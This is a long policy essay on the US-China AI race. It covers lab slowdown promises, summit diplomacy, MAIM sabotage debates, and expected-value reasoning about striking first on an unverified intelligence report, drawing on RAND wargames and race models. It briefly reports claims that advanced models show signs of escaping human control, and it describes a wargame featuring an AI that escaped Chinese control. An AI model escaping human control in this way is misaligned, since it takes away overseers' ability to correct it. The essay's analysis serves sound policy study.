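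Western readers can misattribute Chinese statements, just as Global Times blurred CNAS with the White House. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says Xi called the slowdown a "Cold War playbook", but the official reply that Global Times quotes came from Guo and was milder. The difference matters to an American deciding whether to raise the subject with Xi.

### Promises that depend on competitors

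Amodei's only unilateral commitment for Anthropic was to admit evaluators. The slowdown itself depends on other companies in democratic countries, and eventually on China. A conditional promise is reasonable, because a company that slows down alone may lose the race. But its reliability depends on what each company believes about the others. For example, if a company would gain 2 units from a joint slowdown and lose 3 by slowing alone, it should slow down only when it is more than 60% sure that the others will.

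Competitors could raise that confidence by talking to one another, but agreeing to limit their products may break antitrust law. Altman said in July that any slowdown would have to avoid looking like collusion. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes a possible way around this, Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

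Beliefs about competitors also appear in the companies' written safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed lower safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. Outsiders can test a released model, but judging whether a competitor is about to build one requires judging its plans, and a company that wants to relax its own rules has a motive to conclude that the competitor is.

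Companies also learn about each other through job candidates. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring about it, which gives the other company a false idea of what recruits want. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

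Zvi's larger objection is that Anthropic races to the front to set an example, which makes other companies race harder. Amodei admits part of this when he writes that his approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A competitor that sees Anthropic build faster can't easily tell whether the motive is safety or profit, and has to respond to the speed either way.

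All of these promises depend on a claim about China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published earlier in 2026, Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. By September he wanted Washington to try for some coordination with Beijing. In November he praised its first steps, but still wrote that authoritarian countries must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He may be right that China would keep going, but nobody has tested the claim, because no American government has offered China a joint slowdown. The only way to find out whether China would accept one is to make the offer and check whether China complies.

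### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

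China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so an American sceptic could dismiss the essay as a tactic. Trump has already taken that view of Chinese diplomacy, telling reporters in September that China wants to stop American progress because America is leading. Global Times treated Amodei's warning similarly. Each side can dismiss the other's talk of safety as an attempt to hold it back, even if both are sincerely worried.

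The choice of outlet is some evidence of sincerity. Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, and Beijing is asking those officials to spread AI through the economy. Warning them that AI might escape control makes that job a little harder. A message meant only for Washington would fit better in an English-language newspaper, although the party knows that foreign analysts read Qiushi. But publishing an essay does not commit the party to a policy. If Chinese leaders accept the essay's argument, they should eventually restrict their own most advanced laboratories, even if those laboratories lose ground to American ones. If they only call for others to show restraint, the sceptic's reading becomes more likely.

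The essay makes it harder to argue that nobody in the Chinese leadership takes loss of control seriously. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) writes in one publication that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, and also that AI may cause risks that no country can manage alone. A government that believed both might race and ask for talks at the same time, so neither its racing nor its requests for talks would prove the other insincere.

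### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". On the same day, Trump ruled out slowing down and said he would rather not open American AI up to China.

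Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The American side said much less. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted the next day that the White House had not yet published an account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, shipping, trade and American farmers.

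That week, China published what Xi thought should happen on AI and the United States published nothing about it, so the two governments did not give conflicting accounts of a deal. A reader who mistakes Xi's sentence for an agreement will overestimate how far Washington has committed itself. The Chinese account, for its part, did not mention AI chips, although the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on them three days before the meeting.

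Differences between American and Chinese accounts of a meeting are normal. Each government tends to publicize its gains and leave out its concessions. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, while China named no figure. Both confirmed an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, but only China mentioned an American guarantee to supply engines and parts. An analyst quoted in Texas Public Radio's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) considered the inconsistencies minor.

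A point that both governments confirm is much better evidence than one that only a single government reports, because each would have had reason to correct the other if it made something up. Both confirmed the incident channel, but the accounts published that week do not show both confirming a joint commitment to human control of AI. Trump may still have agreed to that commitment when he met Xi. He had reason not to say so publicly, because he had just lost the midterm elections and had promised not to slow AI development.

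### Has any government threatened to attack?

Neither China, Russia nor the United States is publicly known to have officially threatened to attack a rival's AI project. People who say that one of them would attack are making predictions or recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage as part of MAIM, and Stokes wants Washington to study intervention, but none of them speaks for a government. A reader of the online post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that MAIM's supporters keep presenting what they want as inevitable.

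Some official remarks could be mistaken for threats to attack a rival. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, though people often quote the remark as a statement of Russian ambition. Trump made a similar remark when he replied to the slowdown call that "whoever wins AI wins". Both men were describing what a winner would gain, which may give a loser a motive to attack, but neither threatened to do so. Global Times, a newspaper rather than a government body, was promising to resist an attack when it wrote that China would not let the "fantasy" of strikes on its data centres succeed.

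Some government actions matter more than these remarks. Iran has hit commercial data centres, and Chinese hackers have broken into American utilities. Neither was announced as an attempt to stop a rival from building advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants faced scenarios involving AGI, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Stokes's proposed exercise would probably look similar, and holding it would not show that Washington had decided anything.

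The lack of official threats is slight evidence against any of these governments relying on deterrence by sabotage, because a threat can deter only if the other side hears it. If a government with such a policy would have made a public threat by now with probability 0.4, and one without it with probability 0.01, then silence lowers an initial 5% estimate that a government has the policy to about 3%. Silence is much weaker evidence against a planned surprise attack, since a government planning one would keep quiet. Governments may also have made private warnings that never leaked.

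A report like A's would give an American or Chinese leader today the first evidence of a policy that the other government had not announced. Most of what the leader had already read on the subject would have come from think tanks, companies and newspapers.

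## How to decide on a report that cannot be verified

A leader who receives such a report has to act without knowing whether it is true. After hearing from their ally, A's leaders put the chance that B would attack at 17%. To decide what to do, they also have to consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When striking first would pay

Suppose A loses 100 if B strikes first, and 60 if A strikes first, whatever B intended. The 60 covers B's retaliation, the war that might follow and the damage to A's alliances. If A waits and B never attacks, A loses nothing. With p as the probability that B would attack, waiting costs A 100p on average, so striking first pays only when

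100p > 60, which means p > 60%

To raise A's probability from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2), the report would need a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 19 = 28.5. A's report has a ratio of 4. If A would receive the report 80% of the time when its claim is true, a ratio of 28.5 means that A would receive it less than 3% of the time when the claim is false. Few reports about another government's secret intentions are that reliable, given how many bluffs, planted stories and honest mistakes there have been.

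The threshold depends on how the two costs compare. The table keeps the cost of being attacked at 100:

| Cost to A of striking first | Chance of attack needed | Ratio needed from a 5% start | Ratio needed from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 8 | 42 |
| 60 | 60% | 28.5 | 149 |
| 80 | 80% | 76 | 396 |
| 90 | 90% | 171 | 891 |

If a first strike would harm A as much as an attack by B would, no report can justify striking. Leaders may also underestimate the harm to A from striking. The figure of 60 applies only if the strike works. If it fails one time in four and B then does another 100 of harm, the average harm is 85, and the report would justify striking only if its ratio were at least about 108.

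B may be making the same calculation about A. If B has heard an equally doubtful report about A, also arrives at a probability of 17%, and has the same costs, neither side should strike. If each also knows the other's costs and evidence, each can work out that the other won't strike. But if a first strike cost only 15, both should strike, even though each report is probably false.

A high threshold does not protect completely, because B may take A's precautions as evidence of a coming attack. If A moves its missiles out of their bases, and B thinks this is three times as likely when A is about to attack as when it is not, B's estimate rises from 17% to 39%. If A then evacuates the area around its data centres, and B interprets that the same way, B's estimate reaches 65% and B should strike, even though both precautions were defensive. This is a version of the reciprocal fear that Schelling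 described. It gives A a reason to choose precautions that do not look like preparations for an attack, such as spare transformers.

### How often states have struck first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter classified only three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought such wars were rare partly because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose support it needs.

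Even three may be too many, since 1967 is arguably the only unambiguous case. Korea is the only one of the three in which the attacker fought a nuclear power's forces, and that fighting took place outside the nuclear power's territory.

Three out of 67 is 4.5%, close to A's starting estimate of 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Reiter's figure is the share of wars that began pre-emptively. A wants to know how often a state attacks when it has reason to fear an attack, so it would have to count crises, including those that ended peacefully. Three pre-emptive wars would mean a rate of 1% if there were 300 such crises and 10% if there were 30. There is no agreed list of these crises, partly because it is hard to tell afterwards how frightened a government was.

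Counting only wars also leaves out crises in which fear of a first strike made both governments more careful. Those crises are some evidence that the fear can be managed, but they also mean that the danger arose more often than wars did. The count also omits attacks that never grew into a war, such as a single air raid or a cyberattack, and an attack on a data centre could easily be one of those.

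Reiter's count is most useful for judging A's own temptation to hit B's missiles. It is less useful for judging whether the ally's report is true, because B's supposed attack would be preventive, and preventive attacks have been more common.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would transform the balance of power, and asked what states would then do. They set out a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less tempting. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rated the probability of war as low. If "low" means 1% rather than 5%, A's report raises the estimate only to about 4%.

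Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, doing B 500 units of harm, and a 20% chance that an attack would prevent this. The expected benefit of attacking is then 0.3 × 500 × 0.2 = 30 units. If a war would do B 60 units of harm, B should hold back. If B came to think that an attack had a 50% chance of working, the expected benefit would rise to 75 and B should attack. Better knowledge of where A's chips are could therefore affect B's decision as much as a change in its view of A.

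Their finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one counts against the report about B. But it should worry B, because A is ahead and might one day have a monopoly to protect. B would therefore have somewhat more reason to believe a similar report about A.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for stability than how fast it arrives. The newsletter Import AI drew a similar conclusion from the RAND research, that AI makes war more likely if people believe it will be powerful. A government could attack to stop a weapon that would never have worked. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little control over expectations, because AI companies are heard more than the government and raise money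 by promising a lot from AGI.

Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack even if it expected to lose the race. It could let American companies work out how to build AGI and then copy them, in which case it would rather spy on their laboratories than bomb them. It might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built. But he also cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought peace would ruin them. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat might feel the same.

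### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the winner of the race might be able to dominate everyone else, but James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive.

A first strike that removes a nuclear arsenal has to destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores almost at once. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to work as intended, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If the attacker has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, there is still an 18% chance that at least one survives. At 99% for each target, that chance is 87%. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate these figures reliably, since there would be no real data to use.

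The defender can also respond by cutting its command systems off from outside networks, building decoys, or choosing its launch routes at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that someone had smuggled into a city by truck. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a state needs to deter invasion. Its economy is tiny next to its enemies', but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

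Those who expect a decisive advantage can reply that many of these responses take time. If AI capabilities jump within months, the defender may not yet have agreed to fund its decoys. Fearon accepts that AI could make existing arsenals more vulnerable for a while, that the arms race to repair them would be dangerous, and that a temptation to strike first would make a crisis worse. He also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks that fanciful. A state might also gain great economic power, but Fearon denies that it could use this to control a nuclear-armed country's territory or government.

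Fearon has the better argument on disarming strikes against large, well-hidden arsenals, and this shifts A's decision towards waiting. If B has such an arsenal, some of its missiles would probably survive A's attack, and A's losses from striking first could easily exceed 100. Losing its data centres would be a serious blow to A but would leave its deterrent in place. If B's leaders agree with Fearon, they also have less to fear from A's superintelligence, and so less reason to attack. Mueller's point about belief also applies here, because A has to plan for what B's leaders think rather than for what is true.

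### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams racing to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that knowing more about each other does not necessarily lead rivals to make better decisions.

Each team has a capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity between the teams affects how they value a rival's safe win. At full enmity, a team finds it as bad as a disaster. At half enmity, a team values it half as much as its own safe win.

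The table shows the average chance of a disaster with two teams. In the first column, capabilities range from 0 to 1. In the second, they range from 0 to 0.5, so safety has more effect on who wins.

| What each team knows | Full enmity | Half enmity, narrower range of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 67% |

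When the teams know nothing, cutting safety a little only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so neither cuts very far. When both can see that the race is close, the leader has to drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.1 and still stay ahead, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can keep a safety level of 0.8. Close races are common enough that full knowledge is worse on average than ignorance.

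But a government usually knows a good deal about its own programme, so the practical choice is between the second and third rows. Comparing those rows shows that learning about the rival makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the danger at half enmity, because a team that doesn't know it has a comfortable lead cuts safety needlessly. Secrecy therefore does not always reduce the danger. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the question in 2024. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists their paper among those that show how cooperation can be encouraged in a race, in this case by changing what the rivals know.

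In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the disaster is an accident and any knowledge the teams have of each other is about capability, so A can't use the model to decide whether to believe a report about intentions. The model is still relevant to A's offer to let B inspect A's programme. Inspectors could reassure B by finding that A is far from superintelligence, but if they find that A is barely ahead, both sides may start cutting corners on safety.

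### When a report makes no difference

Researchers at RAND have published several models of the race, and in some of them a report about the rival's plans would be useless even if it were true. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. In a simple version with invented numbers, arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each is equally likely to arrive first. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of arriving first. Accelerating always lowers a country's payoff by 1 because of the added risk.

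| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 7 | 5.2 |
| Accelerate | 7.8 | 6 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 7 they would get by keeping to the normal pace to the 6 they end up with. An accurate spy report on the other's decision would not change either country's choice. If the added risk lowered the payoff by 2 instead of 1, both would keep to the normal pace, and the report would still make no difference. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the risks and rewards, and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

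*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a similar trap. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but in the basic game each side sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. If Root's basic game is right, A should expect sabotage from B even without a report from an ally. But this result depends on the game's assumed payoffs, and A doesn't know whether B's leaders see their interests that way.

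Evidence about a rival is useful in races where each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states, neither of which can directly see whether the other is keeping an agreement. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, each repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

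Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that would cheat to reach AGI first must also fear getting caught. That fear weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. For example, if cheating gains a state 3 units, the other side has a 50% chance of detecting it, and punishment takes away 1 unit for each remaining month, then cheating is worthwhile once fewer than six months remain. A report that B is cheating should therefore seem more plausible late in the race than early on, even if the source is no more reliable.

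Sytsma and Moon also find that restraint can fail when one state merely doubts that the other will allow checks. They recommend that governments build domestic registers of chips, audits and incident reports before any agreement. A government can't prove to a rival what its companies are doing if it doesn't know itself.

### How people decide in exercises

Equations don't account for panic, so RAND also runs games with human players. One of them, Breakwater, is about preventive action in the AI race. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the team built it to learn when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they will take.

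Another exercise is closer to A's position. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's national security team. In the scenario, American intelligence had found that China had an AI system that could repair software flaws very quickly, and the United States was losing its access to Chinese networks. Then cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies. The evidence pointed to Beijing, but the culprit could also have been an AI that had escaped Chinese control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

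The players had no reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and could not determine who was responsible. Many still argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before they lost it. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". In a separate set of RAND exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

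These players lowered their standard of evidence when they thought time was short. They had no new information about who was to blame, but had come to see waiting as far more dangerous. Real leaders might act differently, because players in a game know that nobody will die, and a scenario that opens with an attack invites a strong reply. A leader can guard against lowering the standard in a crisis by writing down beforehand how sure the government would have to be before it struck. Several players asked for advance plans, though mostly for protecting infrastructure and working with allies.

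### Planning for the worst

Many officials would say that a government has to plan for the worst, and Rosato's case for caution about great powers' intentions supports this view. Whether this is good advice depends on the options, and so far A has had only two. Suppose A can also spend 5 on protecting its data centres and adding spare capacity elsewhere, which would cut the damage from an attack by 40.

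| A's choice | Cost if B would attack | Cost if B would not | Average cost at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 17 |
| Protect | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| Strike first | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A planner who looks only at the worst outcome of each choice would strike first, because the worst loss is 60 from striking and 65 from protection. Striking reduces the loss by 5 if the report is true, but the planner still loses 60 in the more likely case that it is false. Protection has the lowest average loss when the probability that the report is true is between 12.5% and about 92%. Having this option raises the likelihood ratio needed to justify a strike from 28.5 to 209.

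Worst-case planners also tend to compare the worst result of doing nothing with only the expected result of acting. If A strikes a nuclear power, it could lose its own cities. If A's leaders include that outcome in the table, the worst case of striking first is far worse than 60, and they would reject the strike under the same rule that had favored it.

A can also compare its choices by regret, meaning how much worse each one turns out than the best choice would have been. If B would attack, striking is best, waiting is 40 worse and protecting is 5 worse. If B would not attack, waiting is best, protecting is 5 worse and striking is 60 worse. Protecting therefore never leaves A more than 5 worse off than the best choice. Leaders who distrust the 17% figure can use this test because it doesn't need a probability.

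### Policies that do well either way

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a national strategy on this kind of choice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to get through the transition without a disaster by making its AI industry harder to cripple and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than by trying to win the race or slow it.

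The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its forces, and so felt pressure to act at the first warning. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive an attack, or "ride it out", so a leader who received an alarming report could wait for a better one. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger describes time as an asset and says that the system became more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings. So spare data centres are useful to A partly because they let its leaders be wrong about B for a while.

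Resilience is also useful if B is harmless. According to a July paper by RAND (2026), damaging AI incidents, including accidents and misuse, may become a permanent feature of life. Backup power and spare computing capacity would help with those incidents too.

Mueller acknowledges that the government pays most of the cost in advance, that private companies may resist, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. He thinks most such protection would not make a rival feel threatened, since things like spare power transformers can't be used to attack. That is true if B fears invasion, but if B fears A's superintelligence, anything that makes A's project impossible to stop could alarm it. A would do better to protect hospitals, power supplies and ordinary computing first, and leave its largest training site no harder to reach than it is today.

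A can also stay well short of superintelligence for a while, since nearing it would supposedly provoke B. A three-month pause before its next large training run would give A time to ask questions. If the report is false, A loses three months, which is a small loss for a country two years ahead but a large one for a country with a three-month lead. Neither side may be able to tell when A is getting close, however. CNAS (2026) notes that AGI might not arrive at a single moment that anyone can observe.

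A can estimate how much an inquiry would help. Suppose a private inquiry, independent of the ally, would support the report with probability 0.8 if the report is true and 0.2 if it is false. Support would raise A's estimate from 17% to 46%, and A would then protect its data centres. Lack of support would return the estimate to 5%, and A would do nothing. Neither result would justify a strike. The inquiry reduces A's average loss from 15.4 to 13.3, so it is worth running if its expense and any harm from delay total less than about 2 on the same scale.

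The inquiry has to stay private. If A announced that it was investigating a plot by B, A's public would expect a response, and B might think that A was preparing an excuse. A can give B a chance to explain itself by discreetly raising the general worry without naming its source. B's denial would mean little, but B might offer access or ask for something in return, and A could learn from either.

### Testing the report

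A should first ask where each version of the report came from. If three agencies repeat it independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 64, but if all three heard it from the ally, the ratio stays at 4. A will often not know which is the case. If A considers the two equally likely, the combined ratio is only about 6, which raises the probability A gives the claim from 5% to 25%. The ratio is this low because three independent agencies would almost never all repeat a false claim, whereas one bad source could easily mislead all three. Spending an hour tracing the sources may therefore help A more than getting a fourth report.

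The ally's interest in how A reacts also matters. To judge it, A can count the warnings of this kind that the ally has sent in the past twenty years and check whether it ever sent a reassuring report. If the ally warned of an attack in six of those years and no attack came, A should put the chance of a false report in a given year at about 30%. An ally that has never reported good news about B is probably not passing on everything it hears.

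Next, A can check whether the ally is acting on its own report. If the ally's leaders believe that B is ready to bomb data centres, they should be spending money to protect their own, moving valuable chips, or at least warning the companies that own them. A can also ask the ally to share the raw intelligence or let A's officers question the source. An honest ally may refuse to protect that source, so a refusal is only mild evidence against the report. Agreement is stronger evidence for it, because someone who had invented the story would be taking a large risk by agreeing.

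The most useful test is a prediction that could turn out wrong. "B will attack if A nears superintelligence" can't be proved wrong until A gets there, so A should ask the ally what B should be doing in the next six months if the report is true but probably wouldn't be doing if it is false. A should write down the answer before anyone looks. The ally might predict that B will start moving its chips away from likely targets. If B would do that with probability 0.6 when it plans to attack and 0.2 when it doesn't, seeing the move would raise A's estimate that B plans to attack from 17% to 39%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 10%.

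Writing the prediction down in advance matters because almost anything B does can look suspicious afterwards. A could take B moving its chips as preparation for war, and B leaving them in place as an attempt to hide that preparation. An ally that won't say in advance what would count against its report has given A no way to find out if the report is wrong.
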